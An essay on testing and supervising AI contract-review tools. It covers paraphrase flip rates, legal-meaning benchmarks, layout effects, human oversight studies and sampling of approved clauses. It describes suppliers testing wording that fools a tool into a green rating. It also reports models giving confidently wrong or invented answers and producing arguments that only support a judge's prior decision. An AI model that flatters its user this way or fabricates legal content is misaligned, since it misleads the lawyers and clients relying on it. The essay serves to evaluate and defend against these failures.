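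A statement about the parties can decide a case. In *ABRY Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a buyer who states in the contract that it has not relied on anything said outside it generally can't sue for fraud over such remarks. *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Johnson & Johnson ruling, under which only an explicit statement of this kind bars a fraud claim. Software that deleted the statement as background would hide from the buyer that it was giving up the right to bring such a claim.

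### Sorting the supplier's three additions

The supplier's second draft adds a market-practice phrase, a reference to section 205 and a statement that the parties are sophisticated and dealt at arm's length.

The market-practice phrase is the safest to remove. It sets no amount or condition, and a judge who needed to know what the market accepts would ask for evidence. But it could matter in a clause without a number, such as a promise of "reasonable efforts in line with accepted market practice", where it helps define how hard the supplier has to try.

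The reference to section 205 also has no effect under American law, because courts generally read a duty of good faith into every contract already. English law has no such general duty, so a customer with an English contract might argue that the reference adds one. The argument is weak, since the supplier only mentions the section and doesn't promise to follow it, but a lawyer should decide whether it could succeed.

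Only the statement about the parties could plausibly change the outcome of a dispute. It makes a court slightly more likely to enforce the cap, which is bad for the customer. A tool may therefore be right to rate the clause as riskier for the customer because of the statement, but it would be wrong to rate it as safer. A company that includes the statement in a paraphrase test should count only changes towards a safer rating as errors.

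### Rewrites that lawyers accept

Plenty of rewording is uncontroversial. In their instructions to annotators, Wang and colleagues pair "The agreement may be terminated by either party with 30 days written notice" with "Either party can terminate the agreement by providing 30 days written notice". It is hard to imagine a dispute that would depend on the difference. But if the original doesn't specify who may terminate, a version that names the company adds a term.

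Lawyers also accept much larger changes. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* describes a study in which 105 American attorneys understood contract excerpts better in plain English, and a second group judged the plain versions no less enforceable. Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* objects that the researchers may have made this result easy to get by leaving out phrases lawyers argue over, such as "consequential damages" and "time of the essence". The objection is fair, but it also supports the case for rewording, because testers can leave out the same phrases.

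How close two versions have to be depends on what a company uses them for. When a lawyer compares the ratings of a full clause and its operative text, a difference only leads the lawyer to look more closely, so an imperfect match wastes a few minutes. A paraphrase test still works with some bad pairs if the company knows roughly how many there are. But when a cleaned version replaces the original, which nobody then reads, one wrong word can lose the customer the whole value of a clause. The critics' examples therefore count most heavily against unsupervised cleaning.

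It is less clear whether lawyers agree on when a rewording keeps a clause's legal meaning. Beauchemin and colleagues had five law students rate, from 1 to 10, how well GPT-4 Turbo's simplified versions of 297 insurance clauses kept their legal meaning. The students' scores matched 26% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict.

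*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) reanalysed the ratings, counting near misses as partial agreement, and got a higher but still low alpha of 0.325. The students still fell into a lenient group, which gave an average score of 7.61, and a strict group, which averaged 4.34. For 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart.

These results are a poor guide to simple rewrites. The students used a ten-point scale to rate whole clauses that a model had rewritten, without seeing the rest of the contract. Deciding whether one added sentence about market practice changes a cap should be much easier. But the results suggest that a company shouldn't let one person label full simplifications, since the flip rate could depend on how strict that person is.

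### Why software can't approve its own rewrites

Baral also tested whether software can detect when a rewrite has changed the law. LexFlip contains 373 small edits to Quebec statutes, such as replacing "must" with "may", swapping the insurer and the insured, or multiplying an amount by ten. The edits keep about 93% of the words but change the legal effect.

On seven common measures of similarity, the altered sentences' scores fell by only 2% to 4% of the gap between the scores for an identical sentence and an unrelated one. An AI judge gave the altered sentences an average of 6.69 out of 10 for preserving legal meaning. It scored changes from a duty to a permission much lower (4.72) than the reverse (8.02), although both change the legal effect.

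A program that checked whether each version entailed the other did far better, with a fall of 67%. But Baral didn't include harmless paraphrases, so the program's false alarm rate is unknown. No lawyers rated the edits, although most of the edits are hard to dispute.

Simple word matching would be a useful addition to a contract test. Software can list the numbers, party names, defined terms and words such as "shall", "may", "not", "or", "unless" and "before" in both versions, and send any pair whose lists differ to a lawyer. This would catch most kinds of edit in LexFlip. It would also flag Wang and colleagues' harmless example, where "may" becomes "can", but a lawyer could clear that in seconds.

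### Layout that the model relies on

Cleaning a contract's text can also make a review less accurate, even when the terms stay the same. In *The Hidden Structure*, Braun, Lilienbeck and Mentjukov (2025) asked two OpenAI models 928 questions about contracts from CUAD, on topics such as exclusivity and non-compete clauses. The models had to answer yes or no and quote the relevant clause exactly. With the original layout, GPT-4.1 was right 67.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers removed extra line breaks but kept every word. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, going from 48.6% to 47.2%.

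Scanned text caused a similar problem. When Braun and colleagues ran images of the contracts through ordinary OCR software, GPT-4.1 scored 49.0%. When GPT-4o transcribed the images instead and marked the headings and lists, GPT-4.1 scored 66.9%. The researchers then moved the task to the model's system instructions and added that the contract would arrive in a structured format. This raised accuracy to 80.0% on the transcription with headings, but only to 56.8% on the OCR text.

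Both models are old, and current ones may cope better. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because a quotation copied from text without line breaks may not match a reference quotation that has them. Even so, a company that uses OCR to find hidden text should be careful about giving the OCR output to the review tool. It can use OCR for the comparison with the visible page, then give the tool a version that keeps the headings, clause numbers and paragraph breaks. It should also give both versions in a paraphrase test the same layout, or it may mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of wording.

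### Which edits to automate

Chen and colleagues list paraphrase, synonym substitution and reordering among the changes that should leave a legal answer the same. For contracts, that list is too generous, because the swap of "automobile" and "vehicle" is a synonym substitution. A safer division would be:

| Edit | Example | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing page clutter | Page numbers, repeated headers | Software |
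| Adding a stock phrase to a clause with a fixed number | "This limit reflects accepted market practice." | Software, after a lawyer has approved the phrase for the governing law |
| Changing between active and passive | "Either party may terminate", with the party named in both versions | Software, with a lawyer checking a sample |
| Replacing a defined term or term of art | "Vehicle" for "automobile" | Lawyer |
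| Removing recitals, citations or statements about the parties | "The parties are sophisticated businesses." | Lawyer |
| Removing bold type or capitals | A warranty disclaimer | Lawyer |
| Changing an amount, deadline, party, exception or duty | "May" for "shall" | Nobody, except as a deliberate material change |

Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two tools. Suppose a test has 100 pairs whose rewrites are labelled harmless, but 20 of the rewrites make the clause bad enough to need a different rating. A perfect tool changes its rating on only those 20, so its flip rate, the share of pairs on which the rating changes, appears to be 20%. A poor tool keeps its rating on all 20 but is misled by wording in eight of the other 80, so its flip rate appears to be 8%. A company choosing the lower flip rate would buy the poor tool, although on the 80 correctly labelled pairs its flip rate is 10%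 and the perfect tool's is zero.

The opposite error also makes a weak tool look better than it is. If a tester labels a change from "best" to "reasonable" efforts as material in a contract where the courts treat the two alike, a tool that responds only to differences in wording gets credit for change alignment.

### A public set of clause pairs

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by publishing pairs of contract clauses with lawyers' judgments on whether each pair has the same legal effect. They could copy the labelling process of *ACORD* (2025), a dataset for finding useful clauses when drafting contracts. One student and two experienced attorneys independently rated how relevant each clause was to a search, and a panel of three to six lawyers resolved disagreements. The ratings do not cover whether two clauses are equivalent.

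A concrete question would probably test legal equivalence better than a ten-point scale. Each lawyer could be asked to describe a realistic dispute that would end differently under the two versions, or to state that there is none. The dataset should name the governing law for every pair, include borderline phrases such as efforts clauses, and keep "disputed" as a label instead of forcing an answer.

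The researchers should also publish how often the lawyers agreed before the panel met, separately for each kind of edit and corrected for chance. The correction matters when most pairs are equivalent, because two people who each labelled 90% of pairs as equivalent at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). High agreement on stock phrases and low agreement on full simplifications would support automating the first and keeping lawyers in charge of the second. If lawyers couldn't agree even on whether a market-practice sentence changes a liability cap, the critics would be largely right, and companies would have to treat every flip rate as partly a measure of their own labels.

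## Whether human reviewers correct the AI or repeat its errors

All four defences leave the final decision to a lawyer. Supporters of human oversight expect a trained reader to notice the tool's errors. Sceptics think that many of the surface cues that mislead the tool also mislead people, and that a lawyer who has just seen a green rating will tend to agree with it.

A lawyer will correct many more of a tool's errors if the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a tool wrongly approves ten bad clauses, and a lawyer reading without its help would miss one bad clause in five. If the lawyer's mistakes are independent of the tool's, the lawyer will catch about eight of the ten. A lawyer who trusts the tool's approvals may catch only two or three, and a lawyer who reads only the clauses the tool flagged will catch none.

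### The duty to supervise

The legal profession's rules call for human oversight of AI. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which applies existing ethics rules to generative AI (GAI), lawyers should understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and verify its output. How much checking is needed "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". A lawyer can check less when earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". New York's model court rule likewise requires people to "carefully review" filings they prepared with AI, as well as verify the citations.

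A company could apply the opinion's sliding scale to its own test results. If its tool almost never changes its rating of numeric liability caps when the wording changes, the lawyer has some reason to spend less time checking those ratings. That result doesn't justify less time on "reasonable efforts" clauses, because rating them is a different task.

In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) quotes these rules and argues that they substitute procedure for evidence. To decide how much to check, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails, how serious the failures are and how often a reviewer catches them. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI measure only how often tools fail. Written policies don't make up for this missing evidence. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed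 documents containing material the AI had made up.

A careful review of the memo cannot reveal a clause that the memo leaves out. According to Williams, reviewers can find an omission only by redoing the work that the tool was meant to do. If the memo lists only problems, it also omits any clause that the tool wrongly approved.

### A trial of people working with a tool

There is some evidence on how often reviewers catch a tool's mistakes, though it comes from court files. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the debtor never responded. Like a supplier's draft, these files contain only one side's account.

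The researchers built a tool on GPT-4.1 that checks seven legal requirements and supports each recommendation with quotations from the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them access to the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The percentages of correct decisions were as follows:

| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
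|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Amount of the debt | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Sworn declaration | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Request no higher than the original claim | 90 | 93 | 91 |

On average, the tool made students 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students avoided.

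These results are stronger evidence that the tool helps people than that human supervision improves the tool. Students with the tool did only one to three points better than the tool alone on six requirements and two points worse on the other, and those differences could be due to chance. Many of the gains also came from students rejecting fewer valid cases, whereas a contract reviewer worries more about missing bad clauses. The results for catching faulty cases were mixed. Students with the tool found 17 of the 18 requests that were too high, compared with 11 for students without it, but they found only 12 of the 19 faulty addresses, compared with 13 for students without it.

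Nobody in the trial was trying to mislead the tool, so the trial can't show how much a supervisor helps when a drafter has fooled it. A supervisor who adds little when the tool makes ordinary mistakes may add much more in that case, or may be fooled too. The students also had to answer every question for every case, whereas a lawyer who receives only a list of red flags isn't prompted to disagree with a green rating.

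But unaided reviewers are a weak alternative. Court staff spend about four minutes on each of these cases. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases that had ended in judgment for the claimant. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and another 10% had defects that should have reduced the award.

Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier trial with 206 law students, in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time and didn't improve the work. This is a reason for contract review tools to mark important words in the draft itself, where the lawyer also sees the surrounding text.

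### Irrelevant details also influence judges

Human reviewers have biases too, and in one experiment they did worse than a model. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had 31 US federal judges decide an appeal by a man convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal issue was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversal. The researchers also varied the defendant's character. In one version he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

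For *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o the same appeal 100 times. When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs with the sympathetic defendant and 24 of 25 with the unsympathetic one. Human judges upheld it every time for the unsympathetic defendant but only 40% of the time for the sympathetic one. Like GPT-4o, the 91 law students in an earlier experiment followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

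None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so unfaithful reasoning isn't limited to models. Three judges even gave reasons that supported the opposite decision, although they had only an hour for the whole case.

The human result comes from only about eight judges for each version of the case, and remorse is arguably relevant to what the defendant intended. Posner and Saran also ran eight further tests in which newer models received the full documents. Sympathy helped the defendant in three of them and hurt him in a fourth. They suggest that GPT-4o missed the details about the defendant because it worked from summaries, but by their own description those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

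If sympathy sways judges but not most models, each can correct the other. Authority cues are a harder case because they influence both. Hou and colleagues found that human researchers, like models, favoured answers with a wider spread of sources, though less strongly.

People and models also share a bias about breaking contracts. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner) describes an experiment in which five leading models from 2025 advised a business on whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal, assuming that it could fully compensate the other side. When the contract fixed the compensation in advance, the models recommended breaking it 8.9 percentage points more often on average. Earlier experiments had found the same tendency in people, who seemed to treat the fixed sum as permission to break the contract. A lawyer who shares this tendency would be a poor check on the model's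 advice.

Dense wording is another source of human error. According to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*, lawyers in the 2023 study of plain-English contracts by Eric Martínez and colleagues recalled about 45% of what they read in traditional contract language and more than 50% of a plain-English version. People without legal training recalled about 38% of the traditional version. The researchers attributed much of the difficulty to long definitions in the middle of sentences. A contract reviewer can look back at the text, so these figures aren't error rates for reviews. But they suggest that legal training reduces the difficulty without removing it, and that a lawyer with an hour to review a long contract could easily miss an exception in the middle of a long sentence.

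### Confident errors and the habit of checking

A lawyer might hope to save time by checking only the answers that the tool is unsure about. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, show how badly this can go. In early 2026, they gave three consumer AI services 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They then counted the wrong answers that came with a score of 9 or 10:

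| Service | Wrong answers out of 60 | Wrong answers with a score of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 |

A lawyer who checked only Meta AI's less confident answers would have found none of its mistakes. The services did worst on ten problems about a 2018 change in the law. In one, Perplexity invented a seven-day notice period where the statute requires 30 days. The sample is small, and the prompt included instructions to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised the services' confidence. Even so, a tool's stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers a lawyer can leave unchecked.

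John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had seen fake AI citations several times rated their habit of checking citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had never seen one. About 82% knew that citing an invented case could lead to punishment for contempt of court, but 71% had received no training in the ethical use of AI.

John and colleagues suggest that students start checking citations after a bad experience. The reverse is just as plausible, because students who check more citations will discover more fakes. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so it can't show which comes first. If experience does teach people to check, a company can provide that experience safely by occasionally planting a wrong green rating in a practice memo. The company would also learn how often its lawyers catch such errors, the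 figure that Williams finds missing.

### Familiar errors and unfamiliar ones

Supporters of human oversight can concede that people are biased and still prefer human errors to a model's. Firms know from long experience what tired or hurried lawyers overlook, and have developed habits such as second readings to deal with it. AI errors are stranger. Arbel and Hoffman, writing about judges who use AI to interpret contracts, describe AI as wrong, and "weirdly so", in ways that are hard to spot among plausible and flattering answers. But they also doubt that AI necessarily adds more error to an already imperfect system.

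The better argument for using a lawyer is that an opponent can't easily test wording on one. A supplier can try out drafts on a commercial tool in private, but it can't show hundreds of them to the customer's lawyer without arousing suspicion. A phrase that works against a popular tool may also work against every company that uses it, whereas lawyers differ in what they notice. The American judge Kevin Newsom listed manipulation by lawyers and litigants among the risks when he considered using language models to interpret legal texts.

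A human reader is harder to optimise against than an AI tool, but can still be manipulated. Drafters have had a long time to learn how lawyers read, and they don't need hundreds of trials to know that few people study the standard terms at the back. A human reader's advantage depends on the lawyer forming an independent view, because a supplier that fools the tool also fools a lawyer who simply follows the tool's rating.

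### Reading before seeing the rating

Lawyers can protect their independence by reading the most important clauses before opening the tool's memo. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, warn that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can anchor a person's judgment. They cite a sentencing experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced the sentence at least as much as precedent did. A green rating could plausibly have a similar effect on a lawyer who is unsure about a cap.

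Suppose the customer's lawyer has an hour. Before opening the memo, the lawyer could spend 20 minutes rating five clauses and writing a one-line reason for each rating. For the liability cap, the lawyer might write, "Red. We recover 30,000 at most." If the tool rated that clause green, the lawyer has a reason to ask which rating is wrong.

The company should decide in advance which clauses go on the list. If the tool chose them, a clause it had mistaken for harmless would never be included. The list should include the terms that could cost the most, such as caps on liability, and some that call for judgment, such as efforts clauses. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that judges may be most tempted to consult AI in hard cases, where it is also more likely to fail, and a lawyer reading an unclear clause could feel the same temptation.

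The tool shouldn't be given the lawyer's rating either. Nielsen and colleagues describe research on judges in Shenzhen, China, who decided on an outcome and then asked a language model to justify it. The model's arguments always supported the judge's decision, which made errors in the arguments easy to overlook. A lawyer who asks the tool "This cap looks fine, doesn't it?" may likewise get arguments for that view whether or not it is right.

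### Random checks of approved clauses

A lawyer who reads five clauses first still relies on the tool for most of the contract. The lawyer can check whether its green ratings are reliable by reading a random sample of the clauses it approved.

Imagine a long contract in which the tool has approved 90 clauses, six of which are bad. The lawyer reads 15 of the 90. The chance that a particular bad clause is among the 75 unread ones is 75/90. If it is, the chance that another bad clause is also unread is 74/89, and so on. The chance of finding at least one of the six is therefore:

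1 − (75/90 × 74/89 × 73/88 × 72/87 × 71/86 × 70/85) ≈ 68%

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because on average the lawyer will find one bad clause and miss five. The calculation also assumes that the lawyer recognises every bad clause on reading it. A lawyer who recognises only 70% of them has about a 53% chance of finding at least one. Even a lawyer who recognises all of them would need to read 35 of the 90 to have a 95% chance.

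A sample with no bad clauses proves little about the contract. If 15 of the 90 clauses were bad, a random sample of 15 would miss them all about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, a clean sample therefore rules out 15 or more bad clauses but is compatible with 14. Finding even one bad clause is a good reason to stop relying on the green ratings and read the rest of the contract, or at least the clauses on similar topics.

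Random checks are more useful for measuring the tool over time. Suppose the company reads 15 approved clauses in each of 20 contracts and finds that 20 of the 300 are bad. It could then estimate the tool's rate of wrong approvals at about 7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 10%, provided the bad clauses aren't concentrated in a few contracts. The company could also compare the rate across suppliers or kinds of clause.

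Software should select the clauses at random, because lawyers will tend to pick clauses that look suspicious, and reassuring wording is designed to avoid suspicion. Reading suspicious clauses is also worthwhile, but the company should count them separately because they would distort the estimate.

### Clauses on which models disagree

A lawyer who checks clauses at random spends most of that time on good ones. Running a second model on the same contract can make better use of the time, because the lawyer can start with the clauses that the two models rate differently.

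Models can disagree strongly even when they agree on the facts. In the basic version of Rizner's experiment, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Every model correctly calculated the price at which breaking it became profitable, so they differed in their judgment about whether to break it. Rizner, who works for the legal AI company Filevine, recommends checking high-stakes advice with several systems. The models tested are old, but current ones may well differ similarly on whether a cap is acceptable.

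Suppose a second model reviews the 90 approved clauses and flags 12, including four of the six bad ones. The lawyer finds four bad clauses by reading those 12, compared with an average of one from reading 15 at random. The second model can be useful even if its overall score is no better than the first's, as long as it makes different mistakes.

A model's overall score can stay the same when its individual answers change, so a company that looks only at the score could wrongly conclude that a change in how questions are presented made no difference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, tested ten models on the confidentiality agreements in ContractNLI. They asked about the same statements in several ways, for example with or without other statements shown alongside. One small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, gave 68 correct answers out of 90 both when it was shown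 a statement alone and when it was shown 16 others as well. But nine of its answers changed: four from wrong to right, four from right to wrong and one from one wrong answer to another.

This also suggests a cheaper signal, which is to ask one model several times and send the lawyer the clauses on which its answers change. Zhang and colleagues asked four models about one statement for each of 93 contracts, repeating each question 12 times with variations in the request. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time for 76 of the statements. A lawyer who checked only the other 17 would have covered about 58% of its wrong answers.

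Six of Sonnet 5's 76 unanimous answers were wrong all 12 times. The other 92% were right, compared with between 80% and 89% for the other models. Jev, a system that selects from fixed answers, did worst. It was the most consistent of the four, but it repeated the same wrong answer for 17 statements, and only about a quarter of its errors were among its unstable answers. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers brought small and uncertain gains, because a vote can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

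Using two different models should help catch errors that only one of them makes, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but it can't reveal errors they share. Developers train models on much of the same text and often on similar human preferences, so a phrase about accepted market practice could persuade both models that a three-month cap is normal. Both would then rate the clause green, and the lawyer would see no disagreement to investigate. Yadav and Gurugubelli suspected a similar problem when a debate between AI agents failed to correct most errors about what a clause said.

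In the example, the models agree in approving 78 clauses, two of which are bad. If the lawyer has time to read three of these at random after the 12 disputed ones, the chance of finding at least one bad clause is only about 8%. If one of the bad clauses is the liability cap, a rule that a person always reads the cap, even if the models approve it, protects the customer much better.
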